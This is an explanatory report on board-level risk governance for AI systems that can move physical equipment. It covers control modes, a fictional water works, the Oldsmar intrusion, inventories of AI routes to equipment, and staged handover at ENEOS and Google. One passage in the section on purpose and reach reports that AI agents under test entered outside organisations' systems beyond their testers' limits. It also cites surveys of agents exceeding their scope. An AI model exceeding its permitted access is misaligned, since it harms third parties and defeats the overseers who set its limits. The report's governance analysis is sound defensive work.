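# Enterprise risk governance for AI systems that can trigger physical actions

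## What changes when AI commands a physical process instead of advising on it?

Enterprise risk governance is how a company decides which risks it will accept, who answers for each, and how its board of directors learns that something has gone wrong. Companies first treated AI mostly as a risk to money, privacy and reputation, such as when a model misjudged a borrower or exposed a customer's records. Companies now also connect AI systems to valves, pumps, robots, vehicles and doors. An error in such a system can injure people, including people who have never dealt with the company, and the board answers for that risk as it does for the others.

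### The control loop

Most automated physical processes run on a control loop. A sensor measures some property of the process, such as the temperature of a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, pump, motor or brake, physically applies the correction. The process responds, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute.

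In the simplest case the controller's work is one line of arithmetic:

correction = gain × (setpoint − measurement)

The gain is a fixed number that an engineer chooses. If the tank should be at 60 degrees but is at 55, a gain of 2 multiplies the 5-degree difference into a correction of 10, for example ten per cent more heating power. At 58 degrees the correction is only 4. This is a closed loop, because the result feeds back into the next command. In an open loop the equipment follows fixed settings regardless of the result, and in manual mode people control everything themselves.

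Control loops are often nested, with a slower outer loop supplying the setpoint for a faster inner one. An AI system in the outer loop can have a physical effect without driving a motor directly, because changing the setpoint changes what the inner loop makes the motor do.

Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or change physical equipment, such as plant controllers, building systems and door controls. NIST counts a system as OT even when its sensors aren't connected to an actuator and a person acts on the readings instead, such as a guard who checks a door after an alarm. Operators normally change setpoints through a screen. Software can do the same if it has write access, which is the technical ability to change a setpoint, a command or the control logic. If a program has only read access, its mistakes can affect equipment only if a person acts on them.

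### An invented water works and three modes of control

The dosing example is an invented case in which a company treats drinking water at 20 sites. Each site adds caustic soda (sodium hydroxide) to make the water less acidic, but at high concentrations the chemical burns living tissue. The right dose depends on the incoming water, and all 20 sites use the same AI model to calculate it from sensor readings. At first, an operator reads the recommended dose on a screen and enters it as the dosing pump's setpoint. Later, the company gives the model write access, and the model sends the dose directly to the pump. If a dose is wrong and nothing intervenes, unsafe water leaves the site 30 minutes later.

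Between those two arrangements lies a third, in which the operator no longer types but still has to consent.

| Mode | Definition | In the dosing example |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory mode | The AI recommends; a person decides and enters the command | The operator types the dose |
| Approval mode | The AI prepares the command; the equipment carries it out only after a person approves it | The dose waits on the screen until the operator accepts it |
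| Direct control | The AI's command reaches the equipment without a person approving it, whether or not someone is watching | The dose goes straight to the pump |

These definitions are easiest to misread when a person is monitoring the system. If an operator watches the dosing screen all night, ready to step in, the system is still in direct control rather than approval mode, because the pump has already moved by the time the operator can see anything.

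Car makers use a finer scale of six levels to describe how a person and a system share responsibility for decisions. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells AI safety services, recommends the scale for other machines as well. At Level 2, the car may keep itself in its lane, but the driver remains responsible throughout. That car is under direct control as the table defines it, because it steers without the driver approving each movement. A company can therefore hold a person responsible for commands that person never approved, so a statement that "the operator remains responsible" does not show which mode a system is in.

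### What direct control changes

When an AI system only advises, its errors have no physical effect unless a person acts on them. If a fouled sensor leads the model to recommend ten times the usual dose, an operator who has entered similar figures for years may well notice and stop. An operator who enters whatever the screen shows won't catch the error, but across 20 sites, different people with different habits each have a chance to do so. Direct control removes that chance, and a flaw in the shared model can affect every site where the incoming readings trigger it.

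Commands also arrive at machine speed. If the model recalculates the dose once a minute, it sends 30 commands to a pump before the first unsafe water leaves the site, and 600 across the company. NIST treats speed as a legitimate reason to automate, because people may be too slow for some processes, but it also calls human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The strength of the argument from speed depends on the process. A vehicle that has to brake within a fraction of a second cannot wait for approval. The water works ran for years with staff typing in the doses, so the case for direct control there has to rest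 on cost or better dosing.

Some physical effects can't be reversed the way a bank reverses a mistaken payment. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, attributes this difference to the lack of a reset in the physical world. Researchers can restart a simulation from a saved state, but a spilled chemical or a damaged part may take a great deal of work to fix, if it can be fixed at all. The monograph concludes that a system acting on the world has to weigh whether it can recover from the state it is about to create, as well as whether the action is likely to succeed.

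The people at risk are often outside the organization. Households downstream of the water works did not choose the model, do not see its output, and cannot detect a bad dose in time. Caustic soda could already cause them irreversible harm when operators worked out the dose on paper, but direct control removes a stage at which a person could have caught the mistake. For a board, the same model with the same error rate therefore carries a different risk once it has write access.

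### What learned models add to older automation

Machines have long acted on physical processes without human approval. *Physical AI* notes that conventional automation already uses feedback control and still works well wherever engineers can specify the task and conditions in advance. Three properties of learned models explain why an AI dosing model needs more attention than the automatic controllers a company has run for decades.

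The first is behaviour that nobody fully specified. An engineer can use the tank heater's formula to calculate, before start-up, what the heater will do at every possible temperature. A learned model gets its behaviour from data, in this case past records of water quality and doses. It will probably respond sensibly to combinations of readings that resemble those records, but no engineer chose its response to a combination that never occurred in them, and testers will know that response only if they happened to try the combination. Many learned models still give the same output whenever the same readings recur. Language models, which generate text in response to text, usually do not, because their developers build in some randomness, as CISA and its partners note. AI agents, which can use a language model to choose and carry out a series of steps, widen the range of possible behaviour further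 because the sequence of actions is also an output of the model. In practice, the write access that the company has granted limits that sequence.

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time as operating conditions move away from the data a model learned from. It can happen even when the model itself hasn't changed. If the water company starts to draw from a new reservoir, or replaces a sensor with one that reads slightly higher, the dosing model keeps dosing as it learned to under the old conditions. Conventional controllers have a similar problem when equipment wears, but plant engineers can inspect the gain, see that it no longer suits the plant, and retune it.

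A large learned model's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, none of which represents a rule such as "add more when the water is acid". When the model produces a strange dose, staff may be unable to find out why, and so cannot be sure that a repair has removed the cause.

The difference between old and new systems is one of degree. *Physical AI* describes a spectrum, from fixed procedures with a little local adjustment to systems that must infer from an instruction what a person wants. A system's position on this spectrum does not determine how dangerous it is. A learned controller has steered the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor, a demanding task in a place full of specialists, but a far simpler model that doses drinking water puts more of the public at risk.

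### Safety and security

In this field, safety means the absence of physical harm to people and property. Security means protecting information and computer systems against tampering, theft and disruption. Companies often assign them to different departments, but the example of a Florida waterworks shows how they are connected.

On 5 February 2021, according to CyOTE (2025), an intruder gained remote access to the water treatment plant at Oldsmar, Florida, which serves 15,000 customers, and used the operator's screen to change the sodium hydroxide setting from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. CyOTE, a US programme on the security of operational technology, says the chemical rose to lethal levels. The county sheriff's account suggests that only the setting rose. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once, with no significant effect on the water (American Society of Civil Engineers,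 *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments*, 2021). The city manager added that alarms on the water's acidity would have sounded if the operator had missed the change. The sheriff also said the water would take 24 to 36 hours to reach the distribution system, according to a notice from CWEA, a Californian water association (*Florida Hacking an Important Reminder About Cybersecurity Training*).

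At Oldsmar, the reported security failure did not become a safety failure because there was an attentive person, a separate alarm and plenty of time to respond. In the dosing example, the model can cause a safety failure without any break-in, by misreading the river and sending a dangerous dose. Passwords and firewalls would not prevent this, since the model is an authorised user doing what the company connected it to do. Exponent makes the same observation about automated vehicles, which can work exactly as designed and still cause harm in conditions their designers did not foresee. The invented works also has far less time to respond, 30 minutes against at least 24 hours at Oldsmar. Giving the AI write access also opens another route to the pump, because an intruder who gets hold of the model, or of the data it reads, no longer needs the operator's screen. A company that hands its AI risks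 to the cybersecurity team alone will have covered intrusions but made no one responsible for the model's own errors.

### The board's part and management's part

Directors do not set doses, but under the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance (2023), the international reference on the subject, they should decide what types and degree of risk the company will accept in pursuit of its goals, known as its risk appetite. They should also ensure that responsibilities are clear throughout the organisation and act on a fully informed basis, which includes satisfying themselves that the company's main information systems are sound. This oversight includes health and safety.

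The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) sets out management's role more explicitly. Managers recommend a risk appetite, identify and evaluate the risks, and design and run the controls day by day. The board approves the appetite, decides how far the company will reduce its principal risks, and checks that managers have put the agreed controls in place. The board also specifies what information it wants, from which source and how often, and keeps ultimate responsibility even when a committee does the work. The guidance is not mandatory, but most large companies would recognise this division of labour. At the water works, managers would choose and test the model and train the operators. The board would decide whether to let software dose drinking water without a person's approval, because that is a question of risk appetite.

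Risk appetite fits poorly here because the idea developed around risks that a company takes with its own money. The FRC still defines principal risks by their potential effect on the company's business model, solvency, liquidity or reputation, so a poisoned household counts only through the damage it does to the firm. The OECD partly corrects this by expecting boards to deal fairly with affected communities. A lethal dose may also be so unlikely that managers who sort risks by expected cost place it near the bottom of the list. The FRC asks boards how well they handle such risks, which combine low probability with very severe impact.

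Whether directors hear about such a risk depends on the reviews that inform them. *When AI Meets the Power Grid* (Antukh, 2026), an article for a US directors' association, describes a board committee that approves an AI model for predicting maintenance at a power station after the proposal has passed every standard company review. Six months later, the pattern of the sensor data shifts, the model misses its maintenance alerts, and a turbine runs past its service threshold. Antukh, who heads information security at the Philippine power producer AboitizPower, names no plant, so the case illustrates a gap but doesn't show how common it is. The model issued alerts and did not control any equipment, yet the missed alerts were enough to leave the turbine running. A review that checked only for write access would also have missed this risk.

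## Which AI systems in a company can trigger physical action?

A company can find these systems by starting with the equipment that can hurt someone and working back through everything that can change what the equipment does. This is more reliable than asking every department which AI it uses. Departments would report the projects they think of as AI, such as a dosing model, but would probably leave out an optimiser that a supplier added to the heating controls, or a script in which an engineer has a language model fill in pump schedules.

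### Tracing back from the equipment

Engineers first walk the site and list each actuator, such as a valve, pump, motor or brake, that could injure people, cause pollution or cut off a service if it moved wrongly or failed to move. For each one, they find the controller that drives it, then every screen, program and outside connection that can write to that controller. They then find whatever can write to those, and keep tracing back until only people remain.

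At the water works, a small controller operates the caustic soda pump beside it. The controller gets its setpoint from the supervisory system, the software that shows operators the whole plant. The operator's screen, the dosing model and the pump manufacturer's remote service connection can all write to the supervisory system, as can a scheduling program at head office that sends out pump running times each night. An AI assistant in the same office has an account in the scheduling program. That puts the assistant four steps from the pump, though nobody at the company would call it a control system.

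The trace has to cover temperature estimates, gains and controller code as well as setpoints. Suppose the tank in the earlier example, whose heater controller has a gain of 2, is at its target of 60 degrees, so the correction should be zero. If an AI system raises the setpoint to 65, the correction becomes 2 × (65 − 60) = 10. If the setpoint stays at 60 but an AI system that estimates the temperature from other sensors (a soft sensor) wrongly reports 55, the correction is 2 × (60 − 55), which is also 10. Either system can overheat the tank, and so can one that rewrites the gain or the controller's code, because that changes every later correction.

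An AI system can influence physical action without leaving a trace on a network. For example, a crew may close a valve because of a work order, and engineers can find that route only by asking crews where their instructions come from. Reliance on an AI system can also leave no trace, as with the missed maintenance alerts at Antukh's power station. To account for this reliance, CISA and its partners advise operators to list the components that depend on an AI system as well as the AI components.

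A large company can't trace everything at once. If each of the 20 water sites has 150 actuators, the company has 3,000. Perhaps ten per site could seriously hurt someone, which leaves 200 to trace first. Because the sites share a design, the engineers can trace one site fully and check the others for differences.

Many industrial companies already keep an inventory of their operational technology (OT), which is a useful start. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide to building one, recommends combining physical inspection with a network survey. It lists 14 attributes to collect first, including the manufacturer, location, communication protocols and user accounts. None of the 14 records whether a device contains AI or which programs can change its settings.

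In the guide's sample ranking for water companies, chemical dosing systems are highly critical, while operator workstations are in the lowest class with the lighting. But at Oldsmar, the intruder changed the dose through the operator's screen. Even if a plant can replace a workstation, it may matter a great deal as a route to the pump. CISA drew up its sample rankings in working sessions with about 14 organisations and does not present them as authoritative.

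The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes closer to what is needed in *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, written with agencies from six other countries. The guidance advises companies to judge each asset together with its connections, and to give priority to outside connections that can change a component's configuration or control the process directly. It suggests gathering evidence from design documents, configuration files, long-serving staff and passive monitoring, which observes network traffic without adding to it. Monitoring shows which programs have written to a controller but not which have permission to write and haven't yet used it, so engineers also need the configuration files. Active scanning, which sends queries to devices, finds more but can freeze or crash old equipment. Because the finished record would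 help an attacker plan, the NCSC advises companies to protect it.

### Eight routes to physical action

The most direct way for an AI system to trigger physical action is to send a command to an actuator. In early 2022 an AI system from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, ran a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 days, a job that experienced operators had done by adjusting the valves by hand. Direct connections like this are the easiest to find because someone had to build them on purpose.

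AI systems that act by changing setpoints are easier to overlook. At some of Google's data centres, an AI system chooses settings for the cooling plant and conventional controllers carry them out. An engineer who inspected only those controllers would see ordinary automation. Suppliers often sell such systems as "optimisation", which gives buyers little reason to think that the systems control equipment.

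An AI system that writes controller code may no longer be involved when that code moves equipment. Siemens sells an assistant, Industrial Copilot, that drafts code for industrial controllers from an engineer's plain-language request. The engineer reviews the code and loads it, and the controller may then run it for ten years. A trace of live connections would miss this route, so the company also has to check the engineering workstations and record which controller programs an AI system helped to write.

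Robots and vehicles combine the AI and the actuators in one product. Examples include Waymo's driverless taxis and, inside companies, warehouse robots, self-driving forklifts and inspection drones. When these machines are missing from the OT inventory, it is usually because a logistics or cleaning manager bought them without telling the people who keep it.

Building systems have a similar problem, because a facilities department or a landlord often runs them. BrainBox AI, a Canadian company, sells software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. Doors belong on the list too, because a lock that depends on face recognition can keep an operator out of a control room during an emergency, or keep people inside a burning building if nothing overrides it.

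A company can also acquire an AI system without buying one. In October 2015, Tesla sent out a software update that turned on automatic steering in cars its customers already owned. Industrial suppliers can add AI to a pump or a chiller in the same way. Purchase records for such a machine may not list the AI, because it was added years after the sale. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They also expect "intelligent devices" that can modify control.

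Office agents reach equipment through other software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes how this works. The developer gives a language model a set of "tools" with a description of what each one does. Each tool is usually a wrapper around an interface that another program already offers. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for these connections, lets developers attach new tools with little effort. Home Assistant, a free program for controlling household devices, offers such a connection, so a chatbot can turn down the heating. In a company the path is more likely to be indirect, like the one from the office assistant through the scheduling program to the pump.

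Finally, AI systems can trigger physical action through work orders that people carry out without checking. IBM's Maximo, a widely used maintenance program, can create a work order automatically when a reading crosses a limit, and an AI model can supply the reading. This is advisory mode, but a crew that closes whichever valve the order names provides no more protection than an operator who types in whatever the screen shows.

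### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice on these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, already cited for its caution about active control. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led the work and published it on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, the AI security centre of the US National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP and several security vendors, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed. The agencies wrote it for operators of critical infrastructure such as water and power, who are not legally required to follow it.

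It sets out four principles for operators. They should understand AI and its particular risks, and train their staff in both. They should consider whether AI suits the task, and whether an established technology would do. They should set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities. And they should build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into any system that contains AI.

The agencies use the Purdue model to show where AI is used. The model is a standard way of drawing an industrial network as a stack of levels, with physical equipment at the bottom and office computers at the top. The lower levels act on the process within seconds or less, while the upper levels are used for planning over days or months.

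| Purdue level | Typical AI use in the guidance | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models | Acidity sensor, dosing pump |
| 1: local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state | Controller beside the pump |
| 2: local supervision | Early warning of equipment faults | Supervisory system, operator's screen |
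| 3: site-wide supervision | Maintenance predictions, advice to operators | Plant records, maintenance model |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and agents for office work, analysis of plant data | Scheduling program, office assistant |

Almost every use in the agencies' table is analysis or advice. AI takes part in control only at Level 1, and the table includes no system like the dosing model, which sets a chemical dose by itself. That may well reflect what was common in 2025. A company that used the table as a checklist would learn where to look for AI systems, but not which of the systems it found could write to equipment.

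A higher level also doesn't always mean that a system is further from physical danger. The agencies place language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant. If the data only flows outwards, as the agencies prefer, an error at those levels has no physical effect unless a person acts on it. At the water works, however, the scheduling program also sends instructions down, so the office assistant at Level 4 can affect a pump at Level 0. The guidance's term "AI-enabled OT system" doesn't show whether the AI can trigger physical action either, because it covers any OT system or network with at least one AI component. It applies to a program that charts pump vibration as well as to the dosing model.

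CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to give explicit details of AI features. Operators should ask where the supplier hosts the models, whether the product can work without a continuous connection to the supplier's cloud, and under what conditions the operator can switch the AI off. A supplier that finds signs that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action should tell its customers. Operators should also request a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program.

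Such a list would show that a chiller contains a model, but not whether the model's output appears on a screen or goes to the compressor, because the list's minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software. The water company therefore has to ask each supplier which settings the AI feature can change, and whether it can change them without approval from the company's staff. A small buyer may get no answer, in which case it can treat the feature as having write access to everything in the machine.

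How much effort to put into suppliers is debatable. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion article for the World Economic Forum, Sharma urges boards to demand an audit of informal automation built inside the company. He says this automation, rather than AI from suppliers, is the primary risk, but he gives no figures. He may be right about office software, but the claim looks weaker for physical equipment, because few employees could build a model into a chiller's controls, while the manufacturer can do it to thousands of chillers at once.

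### Purpose and reach

An inventory might accurately list the office assistant's purpose as "summarises weekly pump reports". But the assistant's account in the scheduling program also allows it to change the running times of pumps at all 20 sites. The inventory needs to record both the assistant's purpose, which describes what it normally does, and its reach, which is everything the account allows and therefore the most it could do if something went wrong.

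The difference matters more for agents than for a dosing model. The dosing model produces one number, which the surrounding software sends to one place. An agent chooses among its tools, so a carelessly worded request can lead to an action that nobody planned. If someone asks the assistant to "sort out the clash in Thursday's schedule", it might email the two managers concerned or cancel a pump's run.

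South points out that even the list of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do if it operates a computer as a person does, by reading the screen, moving the pointer and typing. Such agents bypass the permission checks that companies attach to connections between programs. If an engineer runs one on a laptop while logged in to the supervisory system, the agent can reach whatever the engineer can, including the dose. If it changes the dose, the records may show only that the engineer's account made the change, since an agent's actions often look the same as its user's. CISA and its partners recommend identifying the AI in logs separately from any person or machine.

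In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under test had entered the systems of outside organisations. The incidents are relevant here because the agents went beyond the limits the testers had in mind. A description of the tests would have named the intended targets and left out the organisations that the agents entered. The intrusions were digital, and they are not evidence that an agent has opened a valve or stopped a pump. The agents were also taking cybersecurity tests, so unlike an office assistant, they were looking for ways into computers.

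Milder versions of the gap seem to be common. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, reports that 53 per cent of surveyed organisations had seen agents exceed their intended scope. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

For each system, the inventory therefore needs to cover which writes the company has permitted and where the system could get to if it found a stolen password or a software flaw. An engineer can determine the permitted writes from accounts and configuration files. Nobody can list every path the system might find, but the network layout limits where those paths can lead. For example, if the only link between the office and the plant carries data only out of the plant, an agent in the office can't use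 it to reach the plant, whatever passwords or flaws it finds.

### How complete are the inventories that companies have now?

No survey cited here counts the AI systems that can reach physical equipment. The available evidence is about two related subjects, attack detection in operational technology (OT) and AI agents in office IT.

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 professionals conducted for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Only 13 per cent said they could see every stage of an attack on an industrial system, from the first break-in to the effect on the process. Another 42 per cent had partial visibility with major gaps, and 31 per cent had little or none. SANS says the largest gaps were near the controllers and the process equipment. The survey measured the ability to detect an attacker, so a plant with a perfect equipment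 list could still score badly. But a company that can't see traffic near its controllers will also have trouble noticing which programs write to them, which is the first step in tracing back from the actuator.

Cloud services add to the difficulty. Only 17 per cent of Christopher's respondents reported no cloud use in their industrial or office networks, and 58 per cent reported gaps or minimal coverage in their monitoring of it. Those gaps would extend to AI features that run on a supplier's servers.

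The figures for AI agents are no better. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82 per cent had discovered agents they did not know about, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. Yet 68 per cent expressed high confidence in their visibility into their agents. The association's headline is that 82 per cent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the figure counts respondents who had already discovered such agents. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

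The locations of the unknown agents are more useful for a search. Respondents named internal scripts and automation (51 per cent), platforms for language models (47 per cent) and online software with built-in automation (40 per cent). The last figure counts against Sharma's view that vendors' AI is a lesser concern, even in offices. Only 21 per cent had a formal process for retiring agents, so an agent can keep its passwords and permissions long after its project ends. If a company records when each system arrived but never checks whether anyone still needs it, its inventory will slowly fill with routes to physical action that have no owner.

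Other surveys asked different questions and found the same pattern. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, 21 per cent of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, 32 per cent kept records that were not real-time, and another 32 per cent planned a register within a year. In *Global CISO Insights 2026* by Okta, which sells identity software, 47 per cent of security chiefs felt able to identify all their agents and 46 per cent felt able to control what the agents interact with. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes a survey of 228 professionals in which most organisations had agents active in core systems.

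Most of these numbers come from companies with a product to sell, and all of them rest on what respondents believe about their own networks. Vendors probably overstate the problem because they gain from alarming results, while respondents probably understate it because they can't report agents they have never found. Given these surveys, it is unsafe for a board to accept "we have no AI connected to equipment" unless someone has traced the connections.

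### Classifying what the search finds

A finished inventory may hold hundreds of entries, and a board needs to know which ones to focus on. Four facts about each system are enough for a first sort: its mode, the worst credible consequence of a wrong output, whether anyone can reverse that consequence, and how many sites the system can affect.

"Credible" means physically possible with the equipment on site. If the dosing pump can deliver at most twice the normal dose at full speed, a tenfold overdose isn't credible, whatever command the model sends. The assessment leaves out alarms, interlocks and attentive operators, because the company can't judge whether its protection is enough until it knows what that protection has to prevent.

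The table applies this to five systems at the water works, assuming that the pumps are large enough to deliver a dangerous dose.

| System | Mode | Worst credible consequence | Reversible? | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing model | Direct control | Caustic water burns customers | No | 20 |
| Coding assistant for pump controllers | Approval mode | Faulty code overdoses the water and burns customers | No | Up to 20 |
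| Office assistant with a scheduling account | Direct control | Pumps stop, pressure falls and dirty water enters the pipes | Supply yes, illness not always | 20 |
| Maintenance model that issues work orders | Advisory mode, but crews do not check | A crew opens a pipe that still holds caustic soda, which burns a worker | No | 20, one crew at a time |
| Heating optimiser that a supplier switched on | Direct control | Caustic soda solidifies in cold pipes and dosing stops | Yes, within days | 6 |

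The office assistant is classed as direct control because of the systems it can reach. Judged by its stated purpose, summarising reports, it would have been classed as advisory and not reviewed again. Low rankings for building systems, such as the heating optimiser, also need checking. A common 50 per cent solution of caustic soda starts to solidify at about 12°C, so the heating in the chemical store is part of the dosing process.

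These systems should be ranked first by consequence and reversibility, then by number of sites, and then by mode, which indicates how much stands between an error and the equipment. Ranking by mode alone would wrongly place the heating optimiser above the coding assistant, because only the coding assistant needs an engineer's approval. The coding assistant can contribute to burns in thousands of homes, while the optimiser can contribute to a few days of water that is too acidic.

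Sorting the list by worst consequence puts the systems that could do the most harm at the top, which a score calculated from the four columns may not do. Suppose a company rates severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies it by the number of sites. A nuisance rated 2 at all 20 sites scores 40, while an accident that kills someone at a single site scores 5. The nuisance would go to the board and the fatal accident to a site manager. The drawback of sorting by consequence is that managers can't reduce the list to one number.

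The classification also goes out of date whenever a system's access changes. If the company lets the maintenance model close valves itself instead of sending a crew, the model's row in the table is wrong from that day.

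## How do companies move an AI system from advice to direct control?

Careful companies hand over control in stages. Each stage gives the AI system more influence over the plant and produces evidence that the previous stage could not provide. The table lists six stages for the dosing model at the fictional waterworks. Safe operating limits are the values beyond which the process may cause harm.

| Stage | Evidence to collect | Reason to move on | Reason to go back |
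|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: the model doses a computer imitation of the plant | Doses in normal running and during staged faults, such as a fouled sensor | Doses stay within safe operating limits, and engineers can explain the odd ones | A dangerous or inexplicable dose, or a simulator that cannot reproduce past plant records |
| Running alongside: the model reads live data but cannot act | The model's dose next to the operator's | Engineers have explained every large disagreement | Wild doses when a sensor drops out |
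| Advisory mode | Which doses operators accept, alter or refuse, and how the water responds | Refusals are rare and none concerns safety | An operator refuses a dose that would have harmed customers |
| Approval mode | Whether the pump delivers the dose shown on the screen | Commands and pump records match | A mismatch, or operators who approve without looking |
| Time-limited direct control | Takeovers, alarms, breached limits, tests of switching the AI off | The trial meets criteria that the company wrote beforehand | The model breaches a limit, or an operator has to rescue the process |
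| Permanent direct control | The same records, plus checks for drift | None: this is the last stage | A new model version, sensor or water source |

### From the simulator to the live plant

The best-documented handover was at a Japanese chemical plant, now owned by ENEOS Materials, where Yokogawa's AI system ran a distillation column for 35 days. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored. They had to keep the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible, which conventional controllers had not been able to do.

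Yokogawa trained its controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result, and gradually selects high-scoring actions more often. Many early attempts are bad, so the training took place in a simulator of the plant. Engineers can also use a simulator to test faults that they would never create on purpose in a real column. But if its builders leave out a problem, such as sticking valves, the controller gets no practice with it before running the real plant.

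The engineers then compared the controller's choices with live readings and with records of past operation, including periods when something had gone wrong. Among other things, they wanted to know whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). When they could not explain the controller's behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they sent it back for more training.

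Running the AI alongside the plant doesn't test how the plant would respond to it, because only the operators' commands take effect. Suppose the dosing model recommends slightly too much caustic soda every minute for an hour. The log would show 60 small differences from the operators' doses. Under direct control, the excess might build up, or the model might correct the dose as the water readings changed. Nobody can tell from the log which would happen.

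Past records can be misleading too. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind prepared a system to run the cooling of large buildings. They had no accurate simulator, only some months of records from a rule-based controller that hardly varied its settings. As a result, models trained on these records predicted energy use well, but their predictions often did not depend on the settings the models were supposed to choose. The team exposed the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as cooling engineers expected. Accurate predictions are therefore not enough to justify the next stage if the model will have to choose actions.

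### From typed advice to write access

At ENEOS, operators spent six months in advisory mode, reviewing the model's recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. This tests the model on the real process while operators can still refuse its recommendations. The acceptance rate is hard to interpret, since 99 per cent could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking. Operators' reasons for refusing are more informative, and a company has to ask for them when the refusal happens.

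Approval mode tests the new connection to the equipment. Suppose the dosing model calculates in milligrams per litre of water, while the pump's setting is in litres of solution per hour. Operators used to convert one into the other. Once the model writes to the pump, software has to do the conversion, and an error there multiplies every dose by the same wrong factor. In approval mode, a person can compare the two values before accepting the command. A company that skips this stage tests the connection and the model's ability to run without human approval at the same time. The published accounts from ENEOS and Google describe no approval stage. In both cases, people entered the AI's recommendations until the AI began to send commands itself.

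Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that ENEOS required its time-limited trial to run for at least 30 days wholly under AI control. The trial ran from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS, told a Yokogawa conference that it needed no manual takeover and made no product outside specification. Setting the criterion and end date in advance keeps a trial from becoming permanent simply because nothing has gone wrong yet, though a month without problems is weak evidence about rare failures.

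Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control. But in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that several operators phoned during the trial to ask if they could do so. They were nervous because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A trial should therefore test whether operators will use the off switch without asking, as well as whether it works.

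After a maintenance shutdown, a revised model took control of the column in April 2022. It had run for almost a year when Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS had officially adopted the system. A revision weakens the evidence from earlier stages, because the company collected it on a different model. This problem is greater for the system that Luo and colleagues describe, which retrained its model every day, because no company can run each day's version in an advisory role for six months. A company that retrains this often can either freeze the model or run automatic tests on every new version and reject those that fail.

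*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, includes management of change among its conditions for deployment. Management of change is the formal review and approval a company requires before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures in a hazardous process. The other conditions are a site-specific safety review, validated plant models and procedures, operator training, and approval by an accountable person.

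### Results from Google, ENEOS and Aramco

In 2016 Google introduced an AI system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, and DeepMind reported a 40 per cent cut in the cooling bill. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how, by 2018, the AI controlled the cooling directly at several sites. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different combinations of settings, discarded those with uncertain predictions, and sent the settings it selected to the data centre. The local control system checked them against its own limits before acting on them. Operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

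Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency under direct control grew from 12 to about 30 per cent, still less than Google had claimed for the advisory system. Google had confined the AI to a narrower operating range for safety and expected to widen it later. It published no common baseline for the two figures, so outsiders cannot calculate how much efficiency the narrower range gave up. Even so, a board should not assume that the first version under direct control will save more than good advice did.

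Work on commercial buildings followed, in partnership with the equipment maker Trane. The AI could change 12 settings, including switching equipment on and off, subject to 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could alter the AI's commands. Luo and colleagues alternated the AI and Trane's conventional controller daily for three months at each of two sites, so that both ran under similar weather and demand. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a mixed-use building, even though engineers had first tuned the conventional controller. The developers reported these results themselves, but alternating the controllers makes the results more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the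 trials as two field experiments, not as a broad and lasting rollout.

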